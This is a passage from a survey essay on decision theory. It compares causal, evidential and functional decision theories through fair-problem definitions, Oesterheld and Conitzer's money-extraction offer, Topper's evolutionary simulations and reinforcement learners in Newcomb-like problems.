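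MacDermott and colleagues' taxonomy shows that scoring policies under the prior doesn't settle how to read "if". They treat being updateless as one feature of a theory and its reading of "if" as another, which gives six theories. Updateless CDT, updateless EDT and FDT all score policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed, but updateless CDT defects against its twin while the other two cooperate. Updateless CDT does take one box in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes are transparent, but only because their diagram lets the agent's decision rule cause the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless CDT agent would still pay the researcher in the case where he copied an AI system's original code before it could rewrite itself.

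Someone who accepts FDT may also be unsure which tree is right. MacAskill imagines a physical process, such as a lesion, that tends to cause both one-boxing and money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. In a variant, the process works through a person who looks at the lesion and puts the money in if the lesion will make the agent take one box. That person seems to be a predictor, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill thinks it implausible that this difference should matter so much, and asks about the cases in between, such as a person who barely understands what she is doing.

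Commenters reply that small changes often tip a decision, as when someone choosing between two hotels switches because one becomes slightly cheaper. If an agent gives probability *p* to the first tree and the rest to the second, one-boxing gains her $979,000 × *p* and loses her $1,000 × (1 − *p*), so she should switch when *p* passes about 0.1%. The two acts are equally good at that point, so the jump is harmless. This is a good reply if she is unsure whether she faces a predictor. MacAskill raises the harder question of what would make either tree correct in the intermediate cases, where she might know every physical detail and still not know which one to draw.

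People also judge a finished tree by standards other than the highest average. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study trees in which the agent forgets what she knew or did earlier. They describe two alternatives to choosing the policy that is best at the start. Both require a policy that the agent would have no reason to depart from along the way. One combines EDT with a rule for what she should believe about where she is in the tree. So even when the probabilities and payoffs are settled, one can still ask whether to judge the agent from the start or from her current position in the tree.

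### Fair problems

A ranking of theories also depends on which problems we include. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems. Their fuller definition requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate and the outcome to depend only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair under this definition. The definition excludes problems in which someone scans an agent's brain and fines her for using CDT, or in which a mind reader rewards people now for what they would do in some other problem.

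MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems precisely or explain why it is important, so doing best within it is weak support for a theory. Bomb seems to be a fair problem on their informal definition. Whether FDT loses there depends on whether we average over everyone the predictor might meet or only over people who have found a bomb, and the definition doesn't specify which.

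Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that the definition is hard to make precise. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win it, even though the payoffs depend only on what each player does. Yudkowsky and Soares think the proper comparison is between Fiona in this game and Carl in a game that punishes people for acting like him. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

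Demski agrees that the paper should have given a simple setting with a rigorous definition, and he thinks decision trees provide one. A tree contains only acts, chance events and payoffs, so nobody can use it to state that followers of CDT pay a fine. Every problem we can draw as a tree is therefore fair, but trees leave out some problems of interest. The post by cousin_it gives the example of "Agent Simulates Predictor", where the difficulty comes from what the agent can work out about the predictor by reasoning, and a tree can't represent uncertainty about mathematics.

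*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) has a more explicit definition of a decision problem that could serve the same purpose. The agent chooses a policy π₀. The problem also contains some number of "dependants", such as copies of her or a predictor's models of her, and each dependant *j* acts on a policy

π*ⱼ* = F*ⱼ*(π₀).

The function F*ⱼ* is part of the decision problem. If it returns whatever policy it receives, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. The agent's policy π₀ is the only thing about her that enters the problem, so two agents with the same policy will do equally well on average, whichever theories led them to it.

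Put this way, fairness seems possible to check without any disputed counterfactual. We would see whether people who share a policy but hold different decision theories earn the same. In Newcomb's problem they would. MacAskill's problem, in which the predictor goes by nationality, fails this test because an English one-boxer finds the box empty and a Scottish one finds it full.

But we also have to write down F*ⱼ*, which gives the dependant's policy for every policy the agent might choose, including those she won't. The causal decision theorist will disagree again here, saying that if the predictor has already finished, his model of the agent stays the same whatever the agent chooses now, so F*ⱼ* is constant. The problem still satisfies the definition, but taking two boxes is now best. Similarly, in the game with Fiona's copy, the copy's act varies with her own for Fiona but is constant for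 Carl, so they are playing different games under the same description.

Yudkowsky and Soares have to count the smoking lesion as a fair problem, since it is one of their examples of FDT beating EDT. But whether the agent gets cancer depends on the lesion and not on her behaviour, which might seem to make the problem unfair. They therefore have to treat the lesion as luck, like a coin toss, while treating the contents of Newcomb's box as dependent on behaviour. A two-boxer will reply, as in Murder Lesion, that both were settled before the agent chose. So "payoffs depend only on behaviour" is a counterfactual claim, and it gives Yudkowsky and Soares the list of fair problems they want only if we interpret "depend" as FDT does.

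Another approach is to ask which problems an agent could learn to handle from experience. Vanessa Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their whole environment with ordinary probabilities, for instance because they are part of it. She said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other puzzles of this type. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works through several of them, including XOR Blackmail and versions of Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, with transparent boxes and with a slightly unreliable predictor. Its main theorem gives a condition under which an infra-Bayesian agent can come close to the best decision.

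This framework uses a condition called pseudocausality, which resembles fairness. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what she would do in a situation she has no chance of meeting under her policy. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor violates this condition. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so she can't discover from experience that her box is always empty because she would take both. If the predictor sometimes errs, she will occasionally see a full box, and the condition holds.

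This gives a reason for caring about the class, which MacAskill said was missing, without reference to FDT. It still presupposes an account of the best decision, since the theorem is about how close a learner gets to that decision. A problem can also satisfy the condition without being learnable. Bomb satisfies it because the predictor's error rate isn't zero, but an agent who takes Left would meet a bomb only once in 10²⁴ rounds, and it would kill her. An agent who always pays to take Right sees a bomb nearly every time, and if she tried Left once as an experiment the predictor hadn't foreseen, it would kill her too.

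## Testing theories by exploitation and simulation

Nobody could run MacAskill's bomb case as an experiment, but two other kinds of test look more practical. We can offer agents a deal and see which ones pay the seller, or program the theories into simulated agents and let them play.

Exploitation seems to avoid the trouble with Rachel and Irene. To say that Rachel lost out by taking the $1,000, we need a view about what she would have had if she had refused it. But if someone pays for a bad deal that she was free to turn down, then turning it down would have left her with exactly what she had. The causal, evidential and functional readings agree about that, provided that nothing else she cares about varies with her refusal. (In XOR Blackmail it does. The homeowner is free to keep her $1,000, but an EDT agent thinks that refusing would go with a million dollars' worth of termites.)

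Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a deal of this kind in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They point out that any theory earns less than some rival if a predictor pays the rival's followers, but such a predictor doesn't get anyone to hand over money she could have kept. Causal theorists can also dismiss Newcomb's problem as something nobody will face, whereas sellers have a reason to offer a deal that profits them. Newcomb's problem isn't a deal of this kind, because a CDT agent who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

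### The two boxes

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday he predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. His predictions are 75% accurate, and she knows all this. She can't make her choice unpredictable to him by randomizing.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys Box 1 | empty | $3 |
| She buys Box 2 | $3 | empty |
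| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so buyers lose $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An EDT agent therefore declines, and so does an FDT agent if the seller predicts by modelling her reasoning.

A CDT agent uses the probabilities she has before she decides. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be her probabilities that the seller predicted Box 1, Box 2 and neither. She values the boxes, net of their price, at:

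- Box 1: (*p*₀ + *p*₂) × $3 − $1.
- Box 2: (*p*₀ + *p*₁) × $3 − $1.

The two probabilities in brackets add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. She therefore values at least one box at $0.50 or more above its price, and buys it.

Once she has paid for Box 1, say, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. All three readings then imply that she would have been 25 cents better off, on average, if she had declined. This comparison passes the check that Rachel's and Irene's boasts failed.

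But the readings still disagree about the options she didn't take. On the causal reading, Box 2 would have gained her at least $1.25 on average, because it is full at least three times in four. Someone who declines misses an even larger gain on this reading. If the seller foresees her refusal 75% of the time, the chances of money in the two boxes add up to 175%, so at least one of them would have gained her $1.62 or more on average. All sides agree about what declining is worth, but a causal theorist can still say that the person who declined would have done better by buying a box.

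### A certain loss

The 25 cents is an expected loss, and the two sides dispute how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore want a case in which the CDT agent is certain to lose. A perfect predictor would be enough, but they manage it with the same fallible seller. They add an earlier choice rather than let the buyer undo her purchase for a small fee, because she might foresee undoing it and so not buy.

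The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel Tuesday's offer if she pays him $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will pay, and she can't commit on Monday to declining Tuesday's offer.

On Monday, a CDT agent treats her choice on Tuesday as a fact to predict. She pays 20 cents because she expects that she would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. If she had refused on both days, she would have lost nothing. Comparing a loss of 20 cents with no loss doesn't require calculating an expectation.

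An EDT agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents, so the trouble comes from Tuesday's choice. The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, because a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over without the seller ever looking inside. The blog post *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues more generally that a bookmaker can exploit CDT agents whose causal expectations differ from their conditional ones, though a note at the top says a better version has superseded it.

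### What a causal theorist can deny

The case against CDT depends on the claims that a seller can predict a CDT agent's choices, that CDT recommends buying, that buying is worse than declining, and that a theory with this result is wrong about rational choice. Causal theorists have replies to each of these claims.

They may deny that the seller can predict her. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that he needs only a slight edge. If he correctly predicts 55% of the time which box she will buy, he can put $2.10 in the other one. She then values at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price, but loses about 5 cents on average when she buys. People are often this predictable even when it costs them money. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has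 its source code can predict it perfectly.

A buyer does better if she lets a coin that the seller can't predict choose between the boxes, since she then finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But on the usual form of CDT, she is at best indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a box herself. The seller could also watch her and empty both boxes if he sees her reach for the coin. She would then expect to lose her whole dollar by using it, so she would choose a box without it and be back in the original problem.

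Others deny that CDT tells her to buy. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of CDT that uses the probabilities she had before deliberating. He thinks she should choose an option only if it is best by the probabilities she has when she chooses it. Neither box meets this condition, because deciding on one makes the other look better. Declining doesn't meet it either, because it makes both boxes look full. On this view, she should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and does better than EDT's followers, who decline. If he can foresee it, nothing she could do is stable. In that case Schwarz is inclined to say that declining is still better than buying, though he would understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't settle what she should do.

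One can also keep the usual calculation and change its inputs. A buyer might use a range of probabilities, including some on which Box 1 is probably empty and some on which Box 2 is, and judge each option by the probabilities least favourable to it. She would decline both boxes. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one on every probability in the range. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who call their offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, accept that this change avoids the loss. So even if their argument succeeded completely, it wouldn't show that anyone should take one box.

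They are less impressed by a version of CDT that follows whatever plan it would have been best to commit to before the agent's first decision. She would then avoid the certain loss by refusing to pay on Monday, because refusing on both days is certain to leave her 20 cents better off than paying. But if Tuesday's decision is the only one, she still buys a box and loses money on average. This version also makes her choice in Newcomb's problem depend on trivial details. Suppose that she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she meets the boxes on Saturday. She would take one box because her first decision came before the scan, but she would take both if nobody had offered her the peppermint.

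A causal theorist can also deny that declining was better, because the unbought box would probably have paid. In every row of the table at least one box is full, so a purchase worth $2 was always available, and the buyer was unlucky to pick the wrong box. This reply is weaker than Rachel's because the buyer, like the woman who fled to Aleppo, can't say that she took the most she could get, even on the causal reading. She also knew before she paid that she wouldn't be able to say so.

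Finally, causal theorists may accept the loss but deny that it counts against CDT. Some might say that the theory isn't meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which CDT's defenders treat as showing its merits. Others might say that an agent's choices at different times needn't fit together. That is reasonable in Newcomb's problem if the prediction is made between the choices, but here the seller made his prediction on Sunday, before the choices on Monday and Tuesday.

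### A swap that costs $60

Schwarz finds a case from Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. She put nothing in the box she expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If she expects to swap it, she believes that A contains the bill and B is empty, so swapping would cost her $60 and keeping A would cost her $100. If she expects to keep A, she believes that A is empty and B contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40. A CDT agent therefore swaps whichever she expects to do, and ends up $60 poorer if the predictor was right. Remaining undecided doesn't help her, because swapping looks better in both cases. An EDT agent keeps her box and breaks even.

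But now the readings disagree about the value of refusing to swap. On the evidential reading, someone who swaps would have broken even by keeping A, but on the causal reading they would have lost $100. Schwarz therefore gives the two-boxer's reply, that the predictor has put a worse box in front of CDT's followers. He admits that this is subtler than in Newcomb's problem, because their options weren't worse when they picked a box. On every reading, they could also have saved the $60 by taking B at the start.

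Gallow gives up the neutral benchmark to build a case that is harder for CDT to escape than the seller's offer. Soares and Levinstein had to do the same when they moved the example from Damascus to Mount Olympus.

### Topper's populations

Simulations could allow a more direct comparison, because agents with different theories can play the same games many times. In evolutionary game theory, researchers let successful strategies multiply and see which takes over. Topper (2020) does this with FDT and CDT in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoping to see their dispute "settled empirically". He leaves out EDT because he considers it too problematic and unpopular.

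After each generation of 100 rounds, his program copies 1% of the agents, favouring those who earned most, and removes 1%, favouring those who earned least. It also changes 0.1% of them to a random type. The agents play three games:

| Game | What others can tell about an agent | CDT as coded | FDT as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Her opponent sees a signal of her type, which is right 90% of the time | Always defects | Chooses the best reply to each signal, assuming that FDT agents who see the same signal act alike |
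| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | The predictor foresees, with 99% accuracy, what she would do on seeing both boxes full | Always takes both | Leaves the smaller prize if that policy pays more on average |
| Guessing two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | Everyone knows how common each type is | Estimates the average without counting other CDT agents | Assumes that all FDT agents make the same guess |

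In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and her victim gets 1. The population of 10,000 begins with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and people who always cooperate. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates that they have met another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents later dominate the population.

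FDT agents also take over when they start as a small minority, but only if random changes of type keep occurring. Without those changes, a population that starts with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent stays at roughly that ratio. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect, and neither theory has an advantage.

With the transparent boxes and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, FDT takes over quickly even if everyone starts with CDT. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. In the guessing game, the population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

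### What Topper had to stipulate

The result with the transparent boxes can be predicted from average earnings without running the program. FDT agents get 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and CDT agents get 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. Reproduction turns this gap in earnings into a gap in population, so the larger number of FDT agents isn't independent evidence that they chose well.

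The program also gives each agent her type before the predictor studies her, so the simulated win, like Greene's score, is neutral as a ranking of types. Rachel and Schwarz could accept the result of every run and still think it rational to take both boxes. To disagree with them, we need a reason to think that someone looking at two full boxes should do whatever made her type multiply.

The ranking of types in turn depends on how predictions respond to agents. In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, the signal tracks an agent's real type. Suppose one agent gave off the FDT signal 90% of the time and always defected. She would average 7.8 in the first generation, one point more than the FDT agents she deceived. Topper's rules don't allow such an agent, but among people the success of FDT would depend on how hard it is to fake the FDT signal.

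A different predictor could reverse the ranking in Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose that the predictor in a simulation makes one forecast per generation, based on what most agents do, and either fills everyone's opaque box or leaves them all empty. Two-boxers will earn 1,000 more than one-boxers in every generation, so they will spread even from a small minority. Once they are the majority, the predictor will leave the opaque boxes empty, and the whole population will be poorer.

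The outcome also depends on how agents are paired. Topper pairs them at random, so an FDT agent in a population of CDT agents rarely meets anyone who will cooperate with her. If relatives or neighbours mostly played each other, FDT agents would find cooperative partners sooner, but so would agents who always cooperate.

Finally, a programmer has to decide what each theory recommends, and this seems to explain FDT's lead in the guessing game. In the first round, with a third of the population guessing at random, Topper's CDT agents guess 23.68 and his FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But CDT allows an agent to predict what other CDT agents will guess, as long as she doesn't treat her own guess as a way to change theirs. Topper admits that his CDT agents are "rather shallow" in this respect, though he expects that more accurate modelling would still leave them behind. But in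 this game, if CDT agents worked out what the others would guess and included those guesses in the average, CDT and FDT agents would both guess 20, and both would be right.

Programmers could disagree about how to code a CDT agent even for Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* discusses the proposal that a CDT agent should be unsure whether she is the real agent or a simulation run by the predictor. If she might be the simulation, taking one box might cause the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. A programmer who accepted this proposal could write a CDT agent who takes one box, provided the simulated agent would care what the real agent gets.

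Topper's FDT agents also behave oddly in the prisoner's dilemma. Even when everyone follows FDT and knows it, they defect if the signal wrongly indicates that their opponent doesn't follow it. He would prefer agents with the same beliefs to act alike, whatever signal they received, but his simple set-up doesn't allow this.

### Learners without a decision theory

Programmers can let agents learn from their rewards instead of coding CDT or FDT. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what standard learning methods do when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. In their example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is always careful may cut in front of it, so being known as careful has a disadvantage that a one-day trial wouldn't reveal.

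The learners keep an estimate of how much each act pays. They mostly take the act with the highest estimate, and try the others less and less often. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box may hold 10. The learner's policy is to take one box with some probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The policies are therefore worth

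*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10.

The learners can't find it if they keep exploring. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that uses only acts that are best for someone who has that policy. Suppose that a learner nearly always takes one box. On the rare occasions when she tries two, her policy is almost the same, so the opaque box is almost as likely to be full, and she gets 5 more. Her estimate for two boxes rises and she moves towards taking them. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5. (A learner who stops exploring early might stay with one box because she has too little experience of the alternative.)

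Oesterheld's learner, which repeats what has worked well, ended up following EDT's recommendation instead. The difference comes from the predictor. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor foresees each act with some fixed accuracy. If that accuracy is 99%, taking one box pays 9.9 on average and taking two pays 5.1, so the same kind of learner should come to take one box.

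They think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, because a system can make its acts look random even though someone with its source code knows the probabilities. But in this version the prediction doesn't vary with the act once the policy is fixed, so each exploratory act works like an assignment in a randomised trial. The learner can therefore observe only causal effects, even though nobody gave her a causal theory. Learners that attach values to whole policies usually end up with the policy that is best on average, which here means taking one box.

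In some problems the learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner who always favours the act with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments, can't adopt this policy, so she keeps switching between the cities. Learners who choose more randomly when the estimates are close can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is half as bad, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time, and these learners reliably found it if their randomness declined slowly enough.

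Bell and colleagues also built a problem with three acts in which even these learners can't settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with equal probability, but a learner who comes close to it tends to move away. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors if a loss costs ten times what a win gains and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In their simulations, learners who usually took the highest-valued act but occasionally experimented moved from one favourite act to another in longer and longer cycles. They haven't proved that this continues forever.

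### Agents that already know the answer

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents programmed using the theory that Kosoy works on. Such an agent judges each policy by the worst result that its hypotheses allow. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box contains $1, the opaque box may contain $10, and the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10α dollars, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent takes only the opaque box whenever α is above 55%, which earns the most on average.

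Aryal and colleagues say that their agent makes the best choice "for the correct reason", unlike an EDT agent. But they tell her all the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting his prediction to her policy, and they acknowledge that she has nothing to learn. The rule already specifies what would happen under each policy she might adopt, which is what CDT's defenders dispute. The result shows that the program correctly finds the best policy under that rule.

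Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows how much a ranking can depend on the mix of environments, even without prediction. An agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. In "risky" worlds, the gamble that usually yields more sometimes loses 1,000. They compare their cautious agent with an ordinary one that maximises expected reward, and measure how far each falls short of the best possible results. When 99% of worlds are risky but the ordinary agent starts with a probability of only 1% that its world is, its median shortfall is about 610, against 9.6 for the cautious agent. If it starts with the right probability, the two do equally well. When only 1% of worlds are risky and the ordinary agent starts with that probability, its shortfall is 0.4 and the cautious agent's is 39.6.

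*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a broader class of tests, in which the environment uses a copy of the agent to check how she would behave in situations she never meets. It says that once we formalise Newcomb's problem this way, the best strategy, taking one box, "becomes clear". That is right about the formal problem, but as with the choice of decision tree, a causal theorist can deny that it represents the choice she faces.

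The reward itself may also depend on a decision theory. In *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-Like Problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent who tries to get the highest score from an overseer. If the overseer scores acts by their expected utility, the agent's behaviour depends on both the theory she uses to seek a high score and the theory the overseer uses to calculate it. Suppose the overseer follows CDT, scores the agent before anyone opens the boxes, and uses the same probability of a full box whatever she does. Taking both boxes then scores 1,000 more than taking one, so even an EDT agent who wants a high score will take both.
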